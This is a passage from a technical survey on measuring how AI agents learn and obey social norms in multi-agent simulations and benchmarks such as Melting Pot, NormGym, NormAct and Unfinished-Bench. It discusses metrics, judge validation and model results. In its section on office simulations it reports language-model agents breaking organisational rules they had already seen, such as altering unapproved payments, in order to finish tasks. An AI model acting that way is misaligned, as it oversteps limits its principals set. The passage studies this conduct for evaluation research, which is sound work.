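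The closest evidence on how a community might abandon one rule-maker for another comes from work on naming conventions. After a group had agreed on a name, Bin Tareaf added agents that always insisted on a different one. In human experiments, such a minority can overturn a convention once it makes up 21% to 25% of the group. Of the nine models that had a convention to overturn, two switched when the minority reached 20%, two at 30% and three at 40%, while the other two kept their convention even at 40%. The agents had no rule-maker to replace, but the spread suggests that how easily an authority can lose its following may depend a good deal on the model.

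The scripted members of Skymeadow can't learn, so the newcomer's behaviour never affects which chieftain they obey. If they could learn, a newcomer that backed the wrong chieftain might win some of them over. If the village then followed its example, an experimenter who had counted the newcomer's early harvests as mistakes would have to decide whether to keep counting them that way.

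## How should the background community be built?

Scripted members like Skymeadow's make a newcomer easy to grade, because the right answer stays the same throughout the test, but they make the village less realistic. Experimenters face a similar trade-off whenever they build a community. The table compares the four kinds of member they have used.

| Members | What the experimenter controls | Main drawback | Response to the newcomer |
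|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted programs | Every rule of their behaviour | They can't handle anything the script doesn't cover | Only the reactions in the script |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning, then frozen | The rewards in training, and which agents to keep | Nobody knows exactly what they will do | They react but don't learn |
| Agents that reason by explicit inference | Their goals, starting beliefs and list of possible norms | Heavy computation, and no norms outside the list | They can revise their beliefs about the norm |
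| Prompted language models | Their instructions | They may stray from the instructions or add habits of their own | They can answer, object and explain |

Scripts suit a test of whether the newcomer can discover one particular rule. In Li and colleagues' NormGym, for instance, every member except the rule-breaker mentioned earlier plans a route that avoids forbidden moves. Scripts share a long-standing weakness of rule-based systems. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) note that such systems fail when a question falls outside their rules, although a developer can trace their reasoning step by step.

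### Why test partners and training partners must differ

Agents that train together can succeed through habits that work only within their group. If everyone in training passes on the left, an agent can learn to go left without learning to watch where others are going.

Melting Pot's test protocol guards against this. Researchers may let their agents practise as much as they like in a game's physical world (the "substrate"), but not with the background agents that will share it in the test. The agents under test can't retrain during a test, although they can remember what has happened so far in the episode.

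Each test scenario fixes the proportions of background agents and tested agents. In visitor mode, background agents are the majority, and the scenario usually tests whether the other agents can fit in with established conventions. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they can keep cooperating in their own way when a few unfamiliar agents join. The original suite also includes a test in which copies of a single agent fill every place, which reveals agents that do well only when a different agent takes on a particular job.

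*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* gives an example of what the separation can reveal. In two of the games, some agents trained on the group's average reward earned about as much in training as agents trained on their individual rewards. With unfamiliar partners, the scores of the agents trained on group reward fell much closer to those of an agent acting at random. They had met only cooperators in training, so they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors took advantage of them.

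To make a background agent, the designers decide what it should do and reward it for that in training. The reward can use information that the agents under test never get, such as who has just shot whom. The designers also train it alongside agents that are likely to behave like the ones it will meet later, so that it still behaves as intended with unfamiliar agents. They then watch it for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't.

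Some behaviour is too complicated for a single reward, so the designers train several simple behaviours and write a short program that switches between them. In Clean Up, one agent built this way cleans the river whenever at least two other players are cleaning, and stops if they stop. Its network is frozen, but it still responds to what the newcomers do.

In one scenario for Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, four tested agents that prefer red berries join twelve background agents that Agapiou and colleagues chose for their tendency to plant green. Under the simplifications used earlier for this game, with a quarter of the field kept red, each of the four would earn about 66 per episode, even if they ate all the red berries themselves. In an all-green field, each would earn about 76. Berries ripen more slowly for everyone in a divided field, so the four do better by letting it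 all turn green.

But a high average reward wouldn't prove that the visitors had learned a norm. As in Clean Up, they could leave the work to others. The designers also didn't select the twelve background agents for punishing anyone who plants red. A resident scenario in the same game comes closer to testing enforcement. Its fourteen tested agents are supposed to punish the two background agents if those two plant against the majority's convention.

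### Members with explicit beliefs

An experimenter has to use a frozen network's behaviour to work out what it has learned, because the network doesn't contain a readable statement of the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead built agents whose beliefs can be inspected. Each agent assigns a probability to each of 68 possible rules, updates those probabilities as it watches the others, and uses them to plan its actions.

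Their world combines the orchard and the river from Melting Pot with private territories. Coloured markings show who owns which land but don't keep anyone out. An agent's appearance shows whether its role is cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian". An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 0.01 points for each action.

The rules are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition forbids actions with a certain result, such as stepping onto an apple in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. Agents normally collect apples while respecting the prohibitions, and switch to an obligation when its trigger occurs. No one punishes violations in these experiments. Agents comply because their designers made each broken prohibition count as a loss of 1 point in an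 agent's planning.

In the main experiment, three experienced agents, one in each role, were certain of five norms. A learner joined them for 300 steps, starting with a 5% belief in each of the 68 rules. It assumed that the others shared a set of norms and were certain of them, and it began to comply with a rule once its belief in that rule reached 95%.

The learner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which compares how well each explanation predicts what happened. Suppose it starts with a 5% belief that a certain tile is forbidden. If the tile is forbidden, a member walking nearby avoids it 95% of the time. If not, the member still avoids it 50% of the time, just because its route goes elsewhere. Each avoidance is therefore 1.9 times as likely under the norm, and after $k$ avoidances the learner's belief $p$ satisfies

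$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 1.9^{k}.$$

Five avoidances raise the belief to about 57%, and ten raise it to about 97%. (These figures are illustrative. The actual program calculates the likelihoods by working out how an agent would plan with the rule and without it.)

The learner gains more from each avoidance when the tile is tempting. If the tile lies in a corner, and members would avoid it 90% of the time even if it were permitted, ten avoidances raise the belief that it is forbidden only to about 8%. A crossing changes the belief far more than an avoidance does. Members cross the tempting tile 5% of the time if it is forbidden and 50% of the time if it is permitted, so a single crossing divides the odds that it is forbidden by ten. After ten avoidances of that tile, one crossing would lower the belief from 97% to 76%.

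### What these agents learned, and what they forgot

The learner picked up most of the five norms within 300 steps, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that agents need when they learn from reward alone. The comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because their learner started with a planner, a reasonably accurate model of the world and a list of possible norms that included the correct ones. It also watched community members that plan the same way it does, whereas people would plan differently.

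The learner had trouble with one of the five norms, which required farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist. After 300 steps, its average belief in the norm was only 40%.

The learner also adopted many rules that nobody was following. With all five norms in force, it had adopted 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of its rules were real. Those averages suggest about four correct rules and nine wrong ones. A quarter of the way through, 47% of its rules had been real, so it added false rules faster than true ones as it kept watching. With only one norm in force, 6% of its rules were real.

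Some of the false rules came from coincidences. The members cleaned the river regularly, so it was never more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred that agents must not move when pollution is above that level. Other false rules were near-duplicates. A river that is more than 40% polluted is also more than 30% polluted, so behaviour that supports a rule with one threshold often supports a rule with the other. The program updates its confidence in each rule separately, so becoming confident in the correct one doesn't lower its confidence in the rest.

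Communities with the five norms earned more in total than communities with none, and far less of their orchard dried up. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the cleaning duties. A ban on picking apples from sparse patches had little effect on its own, perhaps because agents had to forgo an apple now for each one it saved for later.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether norms could outlast the agents that held them. They put six agents in the world, two in each role and three of them experienced, and gave them limited lifespans. When an agent died, a replacement took over its role, starting with a belief of 5% in every rule. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps.

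This was partly because a young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The way agents chose which rules to follow also favored prohibitions over duties. Every 10 steps, each agent randomly drew a new set of rules, including each rule with a probability equal to the agent's belief in it. If the new set left out a duty, the agent abandoned the job partway through. An agent with a 70% belief in a duty would finish a job that spanned three draws only about a third of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$), so an agent learning from it would mostly see the duty neglected.

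In a last experiment, three learners started with no experienced agent to guide them. They tried out rules in the same way, took one another's trials as evidence, and came to agree on some norms without any sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tracked this agreement with the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 99% confident in a rule and the third is 1% confident, the ordinary mean is 66%, but the geometric mean is only 21%, because a single low value reduces it sharply. In their runs, the ordinary mean rose gradually, and the geometric mean rose steeply once all three agents believed in the same rules.

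Many of those rules were silly, such as not moving while facing east. Agents that assume shared norms exist can evidently create some by accident. That might help a new group get organised, but the same assumption leads a newcomer to a relaxed community to infer rules that don't exist, as the 6% figure suggests.

### How large and how obedient should the community be?

A larger community gives the newcomer more behavior to observe. Ten members can provide ten examples of avoidance in the time one member provides one, provided they decide independently. If nine of them follow the tenth, the newcomer has seen little more than one decision. In Skymeadow, larger communities also had more critics, and the newcomer conformed more reliably.

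The share of members who comply can matter more than their number. In the worked example, one crossing cancels out between three and four avoidances, so the learner's belief in the norm tends to rise only if members avoid the tile more than about 78% of the time. If members who follow the norm avoid the tile 95% of the time and the rest avoid it half the time, at least 63% of members must follow the norm for the learner to find it. If only 60% follow it, the learner would eventually become confident that there was no norm. It could avoid this mistake by allowing for a minority of rule-breakers, or by keeping a separate record for each member.

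Seeing a violation punished is evidence that a norm exists, even though a violation alone is evidence against it. Suppose agents cross a tile 5% of the time if it is forbidden and 50% of the time if it isn't. Suppose also that the community punishes 90% of crossings of a forbidden tile, while 1% of crossings of a permitted tile happen to be followed by something that looks like punishment. A punished crossing then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 under the norm and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 without it. Observing one multiplies the odds that the tile is forbidden by nine, more than observing three avoidances would.

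If everyone complies, the newcomer never gets this evidence and can learn only from the sanctions it receives itself. A few violations are enough to prevent this. If members approach the tile 90 times during the learning period, the newcomer has a 60% chance of seeing at least one violation when the compliance rate is 99%, and a 99% chance when it is 95%.

### Can language models stand in for community members?

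Community members that run on language models can argue, complain and bargain, which none of the grid-world agents can do. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies Melting Pot's protocol to text-based worlds. It reports on a 2024 contest with five settings, including haggling and collective action by workers. Entrants submitted only the code around the language model, so nobody could win by using a stronger one. The background characters followed designed strategies, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, or cooperating only when others do, and the final scenarios were new to the entrants.

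The entrants' agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues were testing these agents as newcomers and residents, but the weakness in enforcement also matters for anyone building a community from similar agents, because enforcing the norm is a large part of a member's job. In the public goods games described earlier, several models also hardly punished at all. A group of language models may therefore react to violations quite differently from a group of people, and its reactions may change if the experimenter changes the model.

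Wynn and colleagues avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the members the norm and fixing what happens when somebody breaks it. Two members, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, discuss difficult exam questions and follow a rule such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer also follows the rule, the members share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise it receives only "No response."

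Exclusion without explanation is a realistic sanction, since people often do this, but it gives the newcomer no hint of which rule it broke. The newcomer watches some rounds without taking part, but both members always comply, so it never sees anyone else excluded. With only two members, one member's personal habit also appears in half of what the newcomer reads, whether or not anyone enforces it.

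Bădică and colleagues report a broader worry among researchers that many so-called societies of language models lack real autonomy and social interaction. This needn't matter when testing whether a newcomer can find a norm, since a member instructed to refuse to answer provides the same evidence as one that chooses to refuse. It matters a good deal if the experimenter wants to know how the community would change after the newcomer arrived.

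Melting Pot checks its background agents before the test, and the same kind of check would work well for language models. An experimenter could put a scripted rule-breaker in the newcomer's place for 10 to 30 episodes and count how often the members comply, how often they punish the rule-breaker, and how often they punish behaviour that the norm allows. Without these counts, the experimenter might blame a newcomer for failing to learn a norm that the members weren't following.

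## How is compliance with a norm measured?

Counting how often scripted members comply with a norm is fairly easy. A newcomer is harder to score because it can avoid every violation without having learned anything, or learn the norm and still break it.

### Permitted actions and violations

The simplest measure is the share of the newcomer's actions that the community permits. If $\omega_t$ is 1 when the newcomer breaks the norm at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the share over an episode of $T$ steps is

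$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t.$$

The percentage of steps on which an agent doesn't break the rule is usually high, because most steps have nothing to do with the rule. A newcomer that walks 20 steps to a door and crosses one forbidden tile on the way scores 95%. If it wanders for 100 steps and crosses the same tile once, it scores 99%.

Compliance is better measured as a share of the occasions on which the rule applied. In the debate community that Wynn and colleagues built, the rule applies to every message, so they report the share of the newcomer's messages in each round that satisfy the hidden norm. Even then, some rules are easy to satisfy by accident. A model that tends to write long messages may satisfy a rule requiring more than 400 words without having learned it, whereas no model would write "brimble" for "because" by chance. The experimenter therefore needs to know how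 often the newcomer satisfies each rule before it joins the community.

Another simple measure is the number of violations per episode, $\sum_t \omega_t$. This count depends on how the program divides an offence into violations. Under NormGym's rule against entering a marked zone, every step that ends inside the zone is a violation, so an agent that crosses three tiles of the zone commits three violations, while an agent that leaves by the wrong door commits one. The count also depends on how the program assigns responsibility. Agents in NormGym can push one another, and the program never counts a move caused by a push as a violation.

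Some researchers record only whether a run contained any violation. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents do office work in seven simulated organisations. Each task involves something that a rule protects, such as a payment that still lacks an approval, and a program checks afterwards whether the agent changed it. An agent can have a low violation rate because it respected the rule or because it did very little. The model gpt-oss-20b often didn't use any of the work tools, so some of its runs without violations were failures to do the job.

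To test whether a rule changes an agent's behavior, Lee and colleagues also ran a version of each task in which the forbidden action is allowed. Suppose two agents each break the rule in 20% of runs. Without the rule, one takes the action in 95% of runs and the other in 25%. The rule evidently held the first agent back but made little difference to the second, which rarely takes the action anyway.

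### Punishing the right agents

When agents can punish one another, an experimenter can also measure how accurately they punish. The result depends on what counts as a decision. Vinitsky and colleagues count each step on which an agent does not fire as approval, so an agent that chases an offender for ten steps and fires on the tenth is recorded as approving of the offender nine times.

If the experimenter knows which targets had broken the norm, there are two rates to work out: the share of violators that the agent punished, and the share of innocent targets that it left alone. Their average is called balanced accuracy:

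$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{violators punished}}{\text{all violators}} + \frac{\text{innocents spared}}{\text{all innocents}}\right).$$

Ordinary accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose an agent has 1,000 opportunities to punish, 50 of them involving violators. If it never punishes anyone, it is right 95% of the time. An agent that punishes 40 of the 50 violators and 40 of the 950 innocents is also right 95% of the time. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on violators and its accuracy on innocents, is 88%, compared with 50% for the agent that never punishes.

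Balanced accuracy can also obscure mistaken punishments. The second agent scores 88%, although half of its punishments hit innocent targets. Raw counts of correct sanctions, like those from the altar experiment, leave out the violators that agents did not punish.

NormGym's newcomer can't punish violations, but Li and colleagues separately tested whether models could recognise them. They showed models another agent's proposed move, hid any resulting sanction, and asked whether the move would break the norm. They used balanced accuracy to monitor training on this task, which doesn't measure whether a model would be willing to act on a violation it recognised.

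### The welfare of the group

Perolat and colleagues gave formulas for the four outcomes they tracked in the orchard. For $N$ agents in an episode of $T$ steps, where agent $i$ earns a total of $R^i$, these are

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}, \qquad \text{Equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i},$$

$$\text{Sustainability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i, \qquad \text{Peace} = \frac{NT - \sum_i\sum_t I^i_t}{T},$$

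all averaged over episodes. Here $t^i$ is the average time at which agent $i$ collects its apples, and $I^i_t$ is 1 while agent $i$ is out of the game after a hit.

If two agents collect 10 and 30 apples, equality is 0.75. If they collect one apple each from a depleted orchard, equality is 1. Sustainability is about 500 if agents collect apples evenly over 1,000 steps, and about 250 if they collect at an even rate but exhaust the apples by step 500. If twelve agents make 240 hits over 1,000 steps, and each hit removes its target for 25 steps, peace is 6, so on average half the agents are out of play.

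None of the formulas contains a rule, so none can measure compliance with one. NormGym, for example, measures group welfare as the average reward of everyone except the newcomer. A newcomer that cuts across a forbidden zone and leaves quickly might reduce that average less than one that follows the rule but gets in everyone's way.

### Why the task and the rule must count together

NormGym's task success is the share of the newcomer's two goals that it reaches. In symbols, joint success is

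$$\text{Joint} = \mathbb{I}[\text{Task} = 1]\;\mathbb{I}\Big[\sum_t \omega_t = 0\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The table shows four invented agents. All but the lucky finisher are in a room where the direct route to both goals takes 20 steps and crosses one forbidden tile, while a detour around the tile takes 24. The lucky finisher is in a different room, where the direct route happens to miss the tile. The rewards follow NormGym's scale of 10 points for each goal, minus 0.1 for each step and minus 20 for each violation.

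| Agent | Steps | Violations | Actions permitted | Task success | Joint success | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle agent, waits until time runs out | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Efficient violator, takes the direct route | 20 | 1 | 95% | 1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Compliant finisher, takes the detour | 24 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 17.6 |
| Lucky finisher, takes a direct route that misses the tile | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 18.0 |

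If a measure counts only violations, an agent that does nothing scores as well as one that completes the task while following the norm. Measuring only task success fails to separate the compliant agent from one that breaks the norm to finish efficiently. Requiring both task success and no violations rules out the idle agent and the violator, but an agent can still get full marks by luck in a room where the norm never gets in its way. That agent may be running exactly the same program as the violator. No formula can distinguish it from a compliant agent in that room, so the experimenter has to use a room where the norm does get in the way.

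Li and colleagues set up every test so that a newcomer that ignored the rule would probably break it. If the rule closes the bottom door, they seat the newcomer nearest to that door before telling it to leave. If the rule closes some of the seats, they put the entrance next to those seats. If the rule limits how many agents may stand in a zone, scripted members fill the zone and don't leave until the newcomer reaches the zone's edge.

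This makes a planner that always takes the shortest route fail, but some agents that ignore the norm can still succeed. Without penalties, Li and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agents still achieved joint success in 6.7% or 8.7% of episodes, depending on the network design, presumably because their routes sometimes missed the forbidden places by luck. A joint success rate below about 10% is therefore weak evidence of learning. The difference between the two designs was only three episodes in 150.

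Idle agents also occur in practice. When Li and colleagues added the penalties, the agents did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the test episodes on the familiar layout.

A joint score is needed to measure how often an agent completes its task and keeps the norm in the same trial, because this can't be calculated from separate averages. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model planners everyday goals in 550 simulated scenes, where each goal could be reached with or without breaking a familiar norm, such as using a crosswalk. When not reminded of the norm, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. Those two figures are consistent with any joint success rate from 0% to 24.7%. The actual rate was 20.3%, so in about 4% of trials a planner kept the norm but failed at the task.

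Joint success also gives a score of zero both to an agent that breaks the norm once in an episode and to one that breaks it at every step. NormGym scores only the test phase, so a newcomer that worked out the rule by watching can get the same score as one that had to break it forty times to learn it.

The number of test episodes can also make a score look more precise than it is. Each model learns each norm once, then uses the same belief in three episodes on the familiar layout, so the 150 episodes test only 50 separate attempts at learning. If the three episodes for a norm always succeeded or failed together, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 4 if all 150 were independent.

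### When finishing the task means breaking the rule

Joint success is a meaningful measure only if an agent can finish the task without breaking the norm. For each scene, Zhao and colleagues check this by storing a sequence of actions that achieves the goal and follows the norm.

In Lee and colleagues' tasks with a rule, an agent can fully meet the goal only by touching the protected item, and everyone who could give permission is away. The best an agent can do without breaking the rule is complete part of the work, stop and report back. Even an agent that always followed the rule would score zero on joint success, so the right measure is the violation rate, together with results from the version of the task that has no rule.

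### Formulas for competence and compliance

The essay that separated normative competence from normative compliance also proposed a measure for each.

Its measure of competence starts with a collection of possible communities, each with its own norms and ways of punishing. The experimenter compares what the agent earns in them, after sanctions, with what an agent that knew the norms from the start would earn. If the average shortfall is no more than some small amount $\varepsilon$, the agent is competent to within $\varepsilon$ for that collection. One way to write this is

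$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\left[V_\theta^{\text{informed}} - V_\theta(\pi)\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ is a community drawn from the collection $\mu$, $V_\theta(\pi)$ is what the agent can expect to earn there, and $V_\theta^{\text{informed}}$ is what the informed agent can expect.

In the room with the forbidden tile, an informed agent takes the detour and earns 17.6. Against that score, the compliant finisher has no shortfall, the efficient violator falls short by 19.6, and the idle agent falls short by 27.6. The result also depends on which communities are in the collection. Sixteen of NormGym's 50 norms concern the shape of a queue, so an agent that failed every queue norm and succeeded on all the others would have a joint success rate of 68%.

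Now suppose the community sanctions only 1% of violations. The efficient violator's expected loss from sanctions falls from 20 points to 0.2, so it earns 17.8 on average, slightly more than the compliant finisher. An informed agent that only maximized its reward would also cut across the tile, so this measure now rates the violator as perfectly competent and the compliant finisher as 0.2 points short.

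The measure of compliance, called sanction regret, counts the acts that the community classifies as punishable, whether or not anyone punishes them. It is the discounted number of such acts that the agent commits, minus the number committed under the equilibrium policy, which is how members behave when the norm is working. In symbols, it could be written

$$SR(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} v_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} v_t\Big],$$

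where $v_t$ is 1 if the act at step $t$ is punishable, $\pi^*$ is the equilibrium policy, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later acts less weight.

Suppose an agent breaks the norm at steps 0 and 10, members never break it, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Its sanction regret is

$$0.9^0 + 0.9^{10} \approx 1 + 0.35 = 1.35.$$

If members themselves typically slipped once, at step 20, the agent's regret would fall by $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, to 1.23.

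Discounting can understate violations that happen late. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a violation at step 50 adds only 0.005 to sanction regret, so an agent could delay its violations and score almost as well as one that commits none. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the same violation adds 0.61. An idle agent has no sanction regret, so this measure also needs a task score.

To test whether an agent complies when it could get away with a violation, the experimenter has to create situations in which violations go unpunished. NormGym could do this by switching off sanctions in some of its tests while still counting violations. The office simulations already come closer, because the program records violations without reacting to them. Lee and colleagues looked at runs in which the agents were told to keep going until the job was done. In 98.3% of the cases where these agents broke a rule in an internal document,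 the rule had appeared in front of them before they first used a work tool. Most of these violations are therefore failures of compliance rather than failures to find the rule.

### Scoring what an agent believes

An experimenter can also score the beliefs that NormGym's language-model agents write down. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each belief with the true norm and give it a whole number from 1 to 7. With seven models, 50 norms and 200 steps, that came to 70,000 scores. The average at step $t$ is

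$$\bar{J}_t = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{n=1}^{50} J(b_{n,t},\, n),$$

where $b_{n,t}$ is the agent's belief about norm $n$ at that step and $J$ is the judge's score.

A belief scores 7 if it states the same rule in different words, and 6 if it is right apart from a small error or one extra restriction. It scores 5 if it identifies the right behaviour and the feature that matters but gets the specific rule wrong, and 4 if it gets the behaviour right but the feature wrong, or captures about half of the rule. It scores 3 for a small correct fragment, 2 for a vague connection to the rule, and 1 for an unrelated rule.

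A belief can score fairly high even if acting on it always breaks the rule. If everyone must leave by the left door, an agent that believes everyone must leave by the right door would seem to deserve a 5, yet it would break the rule every time it left. Conversely, an agent that wrongly believes the whole bottom half of the room is off limits will never use a forbidden bottom door. The scale is also lenient about invented restrictions, so Li and colleagues separately broke each final belief into individual rules and gave them labels such as correct, partly correct and spurious.

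To check the judge, 30 people recruited online each assessed ten beliefs, giving 300 ratings. A 31st person was excluded for answering unusually fast. The raters agreed or strongly agreed with the judge in 69.7% of cases, were neutral in 16.7% and disagreed in 13.7%.

This is only modest support for the judge. The raters saw its score and reasons before they answered, which probably made them more likely to agree, and someone who would have given a belief a 4 might still agree with a 5. The judge was also one of the seven models under test, so it scored its own beliefs as well as those of the other six. A better test would have had people score the beliefs without seeing the judge's answers, and checked whether the judge gave its own beliefs more lenient scores.

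Zhao and colleagues compared their automatic scorer with a person who applied the same criteria, and the two agreed on 238 of 240 outputs. That is a more direct check, although it relied on one person and an easier yes-or-no question. Lee and colleagues, who used a language model to classify why agents broke rules, had it label 21 runs twice. Its two sets of labels for the agents' stated reasons had a kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

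$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The high value shows that the judge was consistent, but a judge can make the same mistake twice.

### What to compare a score with

A joint success rate of 50% could mean that the norms are hard to learn, the rooms are hard to cross, or half of the tests are impossible. Li and colleagues ran several reference conditions to tell these explanations apart. The figures are for the familiar layout.

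| Reference condition | Joint success | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the norm | 0% | Whether the shortest route can pass by luck |
| Planner with the norm | 100% | Whether every test has a compliant solution |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | Whether the model can follow a norm it knows |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | Whether a person can learn the norms from the same evidence |

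When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, it scored 9.3 points below the perfect planner, and this gap measures its difficulty in following a known rule. Most of the gap came from norms about how and when to move or who may use what, which require the model to count turns or track other agents. The model scored a further 46.7 points lower when it had to discover the norm, and this drop measures its difficulty in learning. Li and colleagues didn't give the other models the norm, so the two difficulties can't be separated for them.

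When a model is told a norm, its compliance score may also depend on whether the norm comes from the user or from a document. Across the twelve models that Lee and colleagues tested, agents that weren't instructed to keep going broke a rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it, and in 32.2% when the same rule was in an internal document.

Zhao and colleagues keep the scene and the goal the same and vary the reminder given to the planner. Compliance was 24.7% with no reminder, 43.9% with a broad one, such as "traffic rules", and 63.8% with the exact rule. Because the norms are familiar, the difference between no reminder and the broad one mostly reflects whether a planner recalls a norm it has already learned.

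Wynn and colleagues needed another kind of reference, because their newcomer's reward for compliance is help with exam questions. In their control condition, the members share their reasoning regardless of what the newcomer writes. The difference in exam accuracy between this condition and the normal one shows how much exclusion lowers the newcomer's accuracy. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of compliance, since a newcomer can answer some questions without help.

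The human score of 88.0% in NormGym is based on the best result for each norm, so it is not what an average person would score. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, an average of four people per norm. Li and colleagues used the best results because they wanted to know whether people could solve the tests at all.

The participants' average could be much lower. Suppose that four people try each norm, and that each person either succeeds completely or fails, with the same independent chance $p$ of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^4$, which reaches 88% when $p$ is about 41%. This is not an estimate of the actual average, because real participants differ and some norms are harder than others, but it shows that a model that scores 55% from a single attempt at each norm might be doing better than a typical person. To find out, the experimenter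 would have to compare the model with the participants' average on the same 25 norms, or give the model four attempts at each norm and keep its best.

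## How well do language models learn a hidden norm from a community?

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven language models that Li and colleagues tested in NormGym. After 200 steps in a community with a hidden norm, it finished its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of tests on the familiar layout. The hard part was working out the norm from the community's behavior, since the leading models could nearly always complete the tasks when norms were set aside, and GPT-5.6 Sol followed most norms once it was told them.

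### Two hundred steps in a café

All the learning takes place in one simulated café, a grid of 11 by 15 squares with a counter, chairs and three doors. Five to nine scripted agents share it with the newcomer. Each has its own errand and wears an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group. One scripted agent ignores the norm and always takes the shortest route. Whenever this breaks the norm, a red X appears on the agent for one step.

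The hidden norm is one of 50, in four families.

| Family | Norms | Example | What decides whether a move is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | The square the agent enters |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on turns divisible by three | The clock, or the agent's own earlier moves |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue zigzags away from the counter, two squares at a time | Where other agents are standing |
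| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right | The agent's group, or what others already occupy |

In an invented run that follows the published protocol, suppose agents may sit only in the bottom-left part of the café. The newcomer has to sit in a seat of its choice and then leave by a particular door. It sits in the nearest chair, at the top left, gets a red X and loses 20 points. In its next reply, it chooses a move and writes its best guess at the norm, perhaps that nobody may sit near the entrance, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Over the following steps, it can see other agents walk past empty chairs to reach the bottom-left corner, and it may see the rule-breaker get a red X at the top. When the newcomer leaves, another agent takes over its role and memory, so the 200 steps can cover several visits.

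After step 200, the program saves the newcomer's latest guess, and the newcomer can't revise it. The newcomer then makes three more visits to the café, one in each colour of shirt, with new starting positions and errands. Everyone else follows the norm during these visits, so the newcomer no longer sees others punished. A visit ends when the newcomer has reached both goals or after 100 steps.

An agent earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation, 5 for each collision and 0.1 for each step. One violation cancels the reward for both goals. A shortcut can't make up for that, because even saving all 100 steps of a visit would be worth only 10 points. If two routes reach the same goals, the one that respects the norm scores higher unless it involves several collisions.

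If the newcomer doesn't know of such a route, though, breaking the norm once and finishing still scores higher than standing still, as it did for the efficient violator in the previous section. During the learning period, a violation can also be worth the penalty if the newcomer learns enough from it to avoid two later ones.

### What the newcomer knows on arrival

The newcomer gets a lot of help. Its standing instructions include the sentence "A social norm may apply, but its description is not provided", the penalty for violations, and a request to consider whether each possible move would break a norm. At every step of the learning period, the prompt also explains what a red X means and gives the goal of inferring the group's norm. So, unlike the care-home robot, the newcomer doesn't have to notice that the café has a norm or work out what disapproval looks like.

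The instructions may lead the newcomer to look for rules about social groups where there are none. They explain that shirt colour marks an agent's group, then ask the newcomer to consider "push outcomes based on class" when it assesses the risk of a collision. But an agent's group has no effect on who gets pushed, and groups matter in only 7 of the 50 norms.

### Which norms were hardest

The table shows joint success on the café layout.

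| Family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All 50 norms | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

The four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. These scores are weak evidence about their ability to learn norms, because the models often couldn't do the errands either. Their task success ranged from 3.0% for Llama-3.2-11B to 49.7% for Ministral-3-8B. Opus 5 had a task success of 95.7%, so most of its failures were norm violations.

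GPT-5.6 Sol's task success was 99.7% when it knew the norm and 86.3% when it had to discover it. Its false beliefs probably stopped it from finishing some errands as well as leading it into violations.

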